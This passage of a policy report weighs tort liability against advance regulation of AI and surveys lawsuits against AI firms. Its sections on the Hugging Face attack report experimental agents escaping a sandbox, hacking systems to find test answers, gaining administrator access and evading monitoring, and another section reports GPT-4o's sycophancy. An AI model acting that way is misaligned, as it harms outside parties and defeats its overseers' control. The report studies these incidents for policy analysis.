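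Often a user made the harmful choice, and a jury may put most of the blame on that user. Jurors may also shift blame towards users and victims when they think the AI was at fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping using a cloned voice. Participants divided the blame between the victim, the user, the company offering the AI and the AI, and 36% gave the AI some of it. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the blame again.

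One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 35% to the user, 40% to the company and 15% to the AI. On the second attempt, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%. Where courts reduce damages in proportion to the victim's own fault, that change would cut the award for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000. Under the harsher rule of contributory negligence, a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing.

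In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. The figure is 27% after allowing for the fact that the other shares have to grow to fill the gap. No comparison group divided the blame twice with the AI still on the list, so participants changing their minds may explain part of the shift. The participants also didn't deliberate together, as a real jury would.

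European lawmakers have tried to make such claims easier, with mixed results. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have given people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. But Nguyen and colleagues note that the EU will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

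### What would each system cost to run?

In Shavell's restaurant example, courts cost less than inspectors because there were many restaurants and few fires. The AI industry has far fewer leading developers, and Ramakrishnan names only five. Checking all of their new models would cost little compared with the harm that a single model might do. Many more companies build products on those models, and most of those products are much less dangerous, so enforcing rules only after harm occurs saves more money there.

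Advance rules can also burden harmless activities and miss harmful ones. Wang and colleagues warn that a rule covering only systems trained with a large amount of computing power could apply to a climate model but not to a small program that spreads misinformation. Firms can redesign their products to escape a technical rule. When the EU regulated crops made by one method of genetic engineering, seed producers switched to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which may be just as risky.

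The main drawback of courts is delay. A lawsuit can take years, and the developer may have replaced the model several times before the verdict. The ruling can still influence how firms build later models, but it comes too late for anyone harmed in the meantime.

### Speed, scale and copies that nobody can recall

The standard economic models treat the harm from an accident as fixed, but a flaw in a popular AI model can keep doing harm in many places at once, because many products depend on the model. If a flaw affects one conversation in a million, and people have 100 million conversations with the model each day, it would affect 100 conversations a day, or 36,500 in the year it might take to get a court order.

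A developer that still controls the model can fix it much sooner, and the fear of paying damages gives it a reason to. Speed and scale therefore don't defeat after-the-fact enforcement by themselves. Open weights are a bigger problem because the developer can't recall them, so the threat of damages can only influence its decision to publish and the precautions it takes before then. That threat may also be weak because, as Ramakrishnan points out, product liability may not cover models that a developer gives away, although negligence law still would.

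### The case for relying on existing law

Legal scholars disagree about how large a role liability should play in governing AI. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, gave it a supporting role. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that it should do much more than fill gaps until regulation arrives, because it directly addresses the main problem with frontier AI. A blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute, describes that problem as developers and their customers getting most of the benefits of more powerful AI while other people bear most of the risk.

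The post's author strongly supports liability but concedes that it doesn't solve every problem. Safety research, for example, benefits all developers, so a firm that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. The firm will therefore do too little research, even if it expects to pay for all the harm its own models cause.

Supporters of after-the-fact law can also point out that much harmful use of AI is already illegal. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses a cloned voice, and existing laws on hiring and lending still apply when an employer or bank uses a generative model. Kretschmer and colleagues observe that Western governments have usually let a technology develop before regulating it, with rare exceptions such as nuclear technology and human cloning.

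*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes reducing developers' liability further. It would protect certified developers from tort claims over harm caused by users' misuse, but leave consumer-protection and civil rights laws in force.

The argument against advance rules is stronger for speech, because an official has to decide what counts as harmful before anyone has said it. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, gives the example of China, whose rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Zhang argues that regulators tend to overreact to new media, and that competition can correct much of the bias and misinformation because people can compare a chatbot's answers with those of other chatbots and other sources. In Zhang's view, courts should step in when someone has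 suffered tangible harm, and then weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented. Zhang accepts that competition does less to protect privacy and copyright.

But lawsuits can suppress speech too. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, quotes the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick's warning that strict liability for harmful speech would also discourage valuable speech. A developer that feared paying for every false statement might make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians at all. Concern for speech therefore favors negligence over strict liability.

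### How the three harms compare

| | False claim about a mayor | Sexual images of a former partner | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Could the developer foresee it?** | The general problem, but not the particular falsehood | Yes | The general danger, but not its probability |
| **Could those responsible pay?** | A large developer could | A large developer could, but the user may not be able to | No |
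| **Would anyone sue?** | Only if the mayor finds out | Perhaps, but the user may be anonymous | Yes, but a bankrupt firm can't pay most of the damages |
| **Can anyone undo the harm?** | Partly, with a correction | Rarely, once copies have spread | No |
| **Would an advance rule threaten valuable speech?** | Yes | Very little | Only if it also blocked ordinary biology |

The false claim about the mayor is the case best suited to after-the-fact enforcement. A chatbot could comply with an advance ban on defamation only if it had accurate information about everyone or never discussed people. A court can instead decide whether one particular statement was false and damaging. Suing can still be difficult. Tran describes a real Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated the mayor in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim didn't go ahead, and it would have raised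 hard questions about which country's law applied.

Existing law helps with the sexual images, but often too late. Governments have begun to criminalize such images, let victims sue and require websites to take them down. These measures deal with images that already exist, and a user can quickly and cheaply make more. This misuse is already well known, so the argument that harms are too unpredictable to regulate before release is weak here.

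Wang and colleagues would regulate the technology itself only if laws about its use are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits exceed the costs. They suggest that these images may qualify, and that a rule could require image generators to have filters that block them. People have found ways around existing filters, and users of open models can remove them, so victims would still need the other laws.

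The threat of damages does not work for the biological attack because no firm could pay them. Attackers face criminal punishment, but some may not care whether they are caught or killed. A precise rule is hard to write because there are almost no past cases from which to estimate the probability of an attack. But a government that waits for better evidence may not get it until an attack happens.

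Some of the advance rules can apply to people other than AI developers. Attackers also need biological materials, equipment and somewhere to work, and Wang and colleagues suggest that regulators look for the steps where they can still stop an attacker. Screening orders for dangerous materials could prevent an attack whichever model the attackers had used. Such controls will become less effective if AI helps attackers make a weapon from materials that nobody screens.

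### What social media can and can't teach

Governments mostly left social media alone until the harm had become obvious. Abiri sees chatbots as the next step after search engines and social media, which went largely unregulated for decades, and warns against repeating that mistake. Zhang draws almost the opposite lesson from the history of communications technology, that unnecessary regulation does more harm than good.

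Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compares the two technologies. Both shape what people see with algorithms that outsiders can't easily inspect, and critics have accused companies in both industries of political bias. But a social network passes on what other people write, while a chatbot produces its own answers. Networks usually remove harmful posts after they appear, whereas AI developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, often without the user noticing.

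Generative AI differs from social networks in ways that weaken the case for regulating their developers alike. From the 1990s, lawmakers generally made internet services liable for users' posts only once the services knew that a post was illegal. Lawmakers feared that treating these services like publishers would hold back innovation. A chatbot's answers, by contrast, come from the developer's own model, and a regulator can test how well the model refuses harmful requests before anyone uses it. Enforcement after release may also be harder for AI, because usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer, whereas many people can see and report a public post. An open model is also harder to withdraw than a post on a social network, because nobody can delete every copy.

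Social media is also a poor test of after-the-fact enforcement. In the United States, a 1996 law known as Section 230 largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The industry grew with few advance rules and little threat of being sued, so its history can't show how well that threat would have worked.

Data breaches are a better test, because companies did face lawsuits over them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes what happened after a 2002 California law required companies to report thefts of personal information. Many victims sued, and by 2015 the average company with a breach was spending $1.07 million on legal costs, more than on detecting and investigating the breach. Companies bought insurance against these costs, and federal officials hoped that insurers would charge less to companies with good security, as they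 do for buildings with sprinklers.

This mostly didn't happen. Checking a company's computer systems thoroughly was expensive, and hackers kept changing their methods. Most insurers based their prices on a company's revenue and industry, so improving its security did little to reduce its premium.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to turn out like cyber insurance, and they favour requiring companies to test their systems and report harms. Tech Policy Press is more positive about cyber insurance, crediting it with making stronger login checks standard. Schwarcz and Wolff note that a company can truthfully tell its insurer that it uses such checks and still leave some old accounts without them. Trout thinks a specialised insurer, ideally one owned by the AI developers it covers, could supervise a few large firms much more closely, but doesn't expect one to emerge unless governments make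 developers insure against catastrophes.

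## What have lawsuits and investigations against generative AI firms achieved?

Lawsuits and investigations have led generative AI firms to pay money, change products and reveal information they had not published. Courts have rarely ruled that a firm broke the law. Many cases are at an early stage and others were settled, so much of what prosecutors and victims say about these firms is still unproven. The most important recent case concerns models that OpenAI had not released.

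### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some experimental models running as agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The models got out of their sandbox, a test environment with no open route to the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

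Hugging Face's own investigation indicated that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

In a report published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had bypassed the controls separating them from the internet, and had compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. OpenAI also said the incident had not affected customer data, which is hard to reconcile with the five datasets unless OpenAI meant its own customers. The company promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

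Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents attacked another company. The dispute is about how much warning OpenAI had, how often similar incidents happened, and whether it misled the public about its precautions.

### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. He sued on 16 November, just under four months after OpenAI announced the attack.

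The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI relies on two general laws, and its title page doesn't cite SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and California says OpenAI broke it by running dangerous tests without proper safeguards and by misleading people about them. The law of public nuisance covers conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares, and California argues that unsafe tests endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

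Much depends on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. California calls it "entirely foreseeable" and gives several reasons:

- OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.
- It knew that its models could find new security flaws, and that they sometimes behaved deceptively or destructively to finish a task.
- It puts safeguards on the models it releases, but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during experiments.
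- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the sandbox and were misusing other people's resources.

California also says that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it to the company days later. The state blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

The first two points come largely from OpenAI's own research and public warnings. Ramakrishnan described this problem with negligence law, under which a firm that studies a danger creates evidence against itself. But California accuses OpenAI of continuing to test after it had learned how dangerous the models were, not of studying the danger. A firm can study a danger and still avoid this accusation by acting on what it learns.

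About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. California says OpenAI and others have since found similar attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. It says that in one case agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

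California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. If those figures are right, the investigation uncovered at least 50 undisclosed incidents. The totals don't show how serious the incidents were, and an agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website is a much smaller problem than one that breaks into another company's systems.

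California alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. If that is accurate, a state with one of the largest legal offices in the country spent weeks asking for information and got mostly summaries. The lawsuit gives California more power to get evidence, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand it over and punish the company for refusing.

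OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson said it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened safeguards across its research systems, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The spokesperson also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This response answers the charge that OpenAI did nothing better than the charge about the subpoenas, because a company can publish a thorough report on one attack and still withhold details of the others.

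### What could California win?

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each consumer a company misled. If the court found that OpenAI had misled a million people, the same formula would give $5 billion. Profits are also hard to calculate, because an experimental model earns nothing while the firm is testing it.

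Court orders may matter more than the money. California has asked the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. To do that, a judge might have to specify how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its tests, and someone would have to check that it complied. Although the lawsuit began after the harm, such an order would in effect regulate all of OpenAI's later experiments. It would apply only to OpenAI, which gives the company a reasonable ground for its complaint about being singled out.

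### Why a rule about release would have missed this

The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental versions that OpenAI had not released, so a law that applied only at release would not yet have covered them. If a law had required OpenAI to send its test results to an agency before release, the agency would have read them after the attack.

A duty to test could have made such an incident more likely, since the agents escaped during a cybersecurity evaluation, the kind of test many proposed rules would require. To find out how dangerous a model is, a firm often has to give it a realistic task and remove the safeguards that would make it refuse. The rules would therefore also have to cover the tests themselves, including how well the sandbox works and whether anyone is watching it.

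General laws such as the Unfair Competition Law have an advantage here because they cover a firm's business practices whether or not it has released a product, so California didn't need to show that anyone had used these models as a customer. Enforcement still depended on somebody noticing the intrusion. Hugging Face, a technology company, detected it, worked out what had happened and told OpenAI, but a small library or clinic might have done none of those things.

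### Private lawsuits over escaped agents

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September, a day before California served its subpoena. LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids "knowingly" accessing a computer system without permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST hopes another California law will defeat the defence that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking. Since 1 January 2026, that law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

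That doesn't settle whether OpenAI acted knowingly. If nobody at the company realised that the agents had escaped, OpenAI can say that it was careless at worst, without blaming the agents' autonomy. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

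A second case goes much further. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders but no damages. It cites news reports that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

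The nonprofits argue that the firms have no reliable way to control their models and no realistic plan to prevent further harm. They rely mainly on statements by the firms' own leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at about 25%. They also cite Anthropic's November filing for a sale of shares, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. In Shavell's terms, Anthropic was telling investors that it could be judgment-proof. The nonprofits want a court to act before any such harm occurs.

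Under a 2004 change to the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must show that they themselves lost money or property because of the unfair practice. A nonprofit that fears a future disaster may find that difficult.

### Florida and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The original complaint was mostly about ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state is seeking damages, OpenAI's profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

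The two sides spent much of the summer disputing which court should hear the case. By mid-July it was in federal court, and Florida was trying to move it back to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). The judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). By then, more than three months after Florida sued, only the venue had been decided.

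On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. The request now also covered the escaped agents. Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The state also wants minors kept off ChatGPT, limits on collecting young children's data, and an end to design features that make the chatbot seem human or prolong conversations.

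Florida, which asked for an order to halt ChatGPT development, argued that OpenAI had already endorsed the idea because its leaders had asked governments to "tie them to the mast". That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a firm can sincerely want a rule that slows everyone down and still oppose an order that stops only itself. OpenAI made this point in its reply, promising to work with states on policies that apply to the whole industry, according to Walker and Lotz (2026), *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*.

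OpenAI had already announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards when Florida's attorney general asked for an injunction, so the request can't have caused the pause. The company also scrapped a new model, according to *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026). Public anger, fear of further lawsuits and genuine alarm inside the company could all have contributed, and the timing doesn't show which mattered most.

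Florida's filing also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. This is a different count from California's 80 and covers a broad range of problematic behaviour, including attempts to get around monitoring. Most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused harm outside the firms.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has been asking similar questions nationally, using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is not a finding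 of wrongdoing, but Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models. This suggests that an investigation can affect a firm's plans well before any penalty.

### Chatbots and young people

The lawsuits over chatbots and young people have been in the courts longer. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in October 2024, alleging that a defective and addictive product had contributed to his death.

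Character.AI and Google argued that the chatbot's words were free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims continue. The ruling showed that a free-speech argument wouldn't automatically end such cases, but the judge did not find that the chatbot caused the death. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided who was at fault.

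Character.AI announced extra protections on the day Garcia sued. Its largest change came over a year later, in November 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company explained that decision by citing news reports and questions from regulators. The lawsuit probably helped to prompt both changes, but it wasn't the only pressure.

OpenAI acted faster after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drawn him away from his family. That day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls at the end of September. OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death, and has said in court that he misused the product and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more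 than 100 times.

In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware also warned OpenAI of "serious concerns" about the safety of children using ChatGPT (O'Brien and Beaty, *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, 2025). They have special powers over OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it, and they were deciding whether to oppose its plan to restructure. Later that month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In October both officials let the restructuring go ahead after OpenAI made safety commitments, including that a committee could halt a model's release.

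The officials were in an unusually strong position for regulators because OpenAI needed their cooperation at once. They could bargain for promises about future models without first proving that the company had broken the law. This power came from OpenAI's history as a nonprofit, so officials would not have it over most other AI firms.

The changes to ChatGPT have not ended the litigation. By November 2026, according to Boone, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children and adults, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

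Private plaintiffs are also trying several legal theories at once. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, alleges defective design and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence. Plaintiffs have good reason to bring both kinds of claim until higher courts decide whether a chatbot counts as a product.

Free speech remains a contested defence. A widow suing OpenAI has told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. The Florida Attorney General says that state prosecutors read the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT and then opened a criminal investigation, about a year after the attack.

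Cases like these benefit from the written record that a private chatbot conversation leaves. The Raines found their son's conversations on his phone, and Florida's prosecutors had the gunman's logs. Such records let a court see exactly what the chatbot told someone, but not whether the person would have acted differently without it. These records usually come to light only after something terrible has happened.

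### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, xAI's chatbot, caused harm that was visible almost immediately because it posted images publicly on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to edit photographs of real women and girls to show them in bikinis or less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

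Governments acted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026. California began investigating xAI two days later, and then sent the company a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under a law on online platforms.

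X limited Grok's image features on the network to paying subscribers on 9 January. Less than a week later, it announced it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Both changes came before any court had ruled. But Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still got sexualised images for most of their requests, even when they told it the people in the pictures had not consented.

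This case suggests that regulators can act faster when the harm is visible. Ofcom and California didn't need a subpoena to learn that something was wrong, because anyone could see the pictures. The threat of a nationwide block was also more immediate than a fine. Even so, millions of images existed before the main restrictions, and xAI could have tested for this well-known misuse before launching the feature.

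### Anthropic and the pirated books

The largest known payment came from a copyright case against Anthropic, which downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites between 2021 and 2022. Three authors sued in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. This was one of the few cases in which a court ruled that the law did not protect part of a leading AI firm's conduct.

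Alsup then let the authors sue on behalf of a large class of copyright owners, which greatly increased the damages Anthropic could face. American law allows damages of at least $750 for each infringed work in a case like this, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The eventual settlement covered about 480,000 works, so a trial could have cost Anthropic from $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not admit wrongdoing. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to the Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

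Anthropic began changing how it obtains books months before the authors sued. According to Alsup's ruling, it hired someone early in 2024 to acquire books in bulk, then bought millions of printed copies and scanned them. The settlement therefore can't explain the change, though Anthropic may have been worried about being sued, which is how liability is supposed to work. The settlement does give other developers a price for the conduct it covers.

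The settlement also leaves open whether firms may train on copyrighted books without permission, since it covers Anthropic's past copying and gives no permission for future training. Another California judge ruled for Meta in June 2025 but suggested that such training would often be illegal. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the combined cases against them were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

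### How much credit does enforcement deserve?

| Case | From harm to first lawsuit or official investigation | What outsiders learned | Remedy sought or obtained | Main change by the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About two months | More than 80 loss-of-control incidents, according to California | California seeks court orders, penalties and profits | Promised better isolation and monitoring before California sued |
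| Character.AI (Garcia) | Eight months | The boy's conversations | Settlement on undisclosed terms | Ended open-ended chats for under-18s, 21 months after the death |
| ChatGPT (Raine) | Four months | The boy's conversations | The parents seek damages and court orders | Added parental controls, five months after the death |
| Grok | About three weeks | The public could see many of the images | California demanded that xAI stop | Restricted image editing within about three weeks |
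| Anthropic's books | Over three years | How Anthropic obtained its books | $1.5 billion and destruction of the files | Bought and scanned printed books before the authors sued |

Supporters of after-the-fact enforcement can fairly say that all of this happened without a licensing law. Nobody had to predict that agents would escape from a test or define a dangerous chatbot. Laws on nuisance, defective products and copyright applied to the new technology with few changes. California added its rule against blaming an autonomous AI, but that is a small change compared with creating an approval system.

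Firms have also changed their products before losing in court. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and X restricted Grok within weeks. Writing detailed rules for either product could have taken a regulator years. Counting only final judgments would underestimate what enforcement achieves, because the threat of one can be enough to make a firm act.

It is harder to say how much of the change the legal threat caused, because lawsuits arrived together with news coverage, political pressure and worried customers, and no comparable firm faced the publicity without the legal risk. Some of the changes also work less well than their descriptions suggest, as the later tests of Grok showed, and finding out whether a new safeguard works takes much longer than publishing it.

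Plaintiffs have obtained money most easily where the law already set an amount for the harm. Copyright owners could identify their books, join together and rely on a minimum payment for each book, so they didn't have to prove how much each author had lost. An escaped agent that reads a few datasets may do little measurable harm, even if the same failure could be disastrous next time, so compensation for the first incident won't reflect the danger. California and the nonprofits are therefore asking for court orders about future tests.

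The record is also biased towards visible harms. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion, parents found their children's conversations with chatbots, and Grok posted its images publicly. If California's figures are right, the public did not know about most of OpenAI's loss-of-control incidents until an investigator asked about them. The investigator asked because one of the incidents had affected a company able to recognise it.

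## How do commercial incentives override safety concerns inside firms?

A firm keeps all the revenue from releasing a model early but pays for only part of the harm, and if it waits, a rival may release first. These incentives can lead even managers who aren't unusually reckless to release a model too early.

Suppose a firm has finished a model and could spend three more months testing it. The delay would cost $150 million in sales, and the tests would cut expected harm to other people by $400 million. Waiting makes financial sense for the firm only if it expects to pay for more than 37.5% of that $400 million.

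Suppose a rival is about to release a similar model, so a delay would also lose the firm customers worth $200 million. The firm would then wait only if it expected to pay for more than 87.5% of the harm. Losing these customers more than doubles the firm's cost of waiting, but society is hardly worse off because the rival gains them.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competition could push developers to take risks. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

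The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The term *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, two things change:

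- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ.
- If it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/*n*.

Teams cut safety until further cuts would hurt them as much as help them. This happens at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is the enmity between them, and µ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. If µ is at least *en*, teams take every precaution. Otherwise, safety falls with more teams or more enmity and rises when skill matters more.

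The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows their results for µ = 4, where the largest possible capability gap between teams counts four times as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
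| 2 | 1 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |

Information makes the race more dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster.

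More competitors usually increase the risk, but the last two rows are an exception. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the best one is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues also find that public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low.

The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Real AI firms release new systems every few months and share the market, so a firm that comes second usually survives. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Still, it shows that making firms pay for harm may not be enough. Every team in the model bears the full harm of a disaster, but teams still cut safety because they also lose if a rival wins.

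### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot much more sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. A week later, OpenAI gave its account of the decision to release the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Part of the cause was that OpenAI had begun training the model with rewards for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

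Before release, the update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, but some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

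OpenAI's account doesn't mention revenue or rivals, and the testers had worried about tone without identifying sycophancy, so managers did not knowingly overrule a specific safety warning. The commercial influence was less direct. User approval keeps people subscribing, so a firm has good reason to measure it carefully, but its evidence of a safety problem may be only a few people's impressions. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unhealthy personality, even when users like the model.

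### Less time for testing

Reporters have twice described OpenAI shortening its safety tests. In one case, the Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed tests for the original GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test some of OpenAI's newer models, whereas testers had six months with GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Sources blamed competitive pressure for the shorter testing time. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

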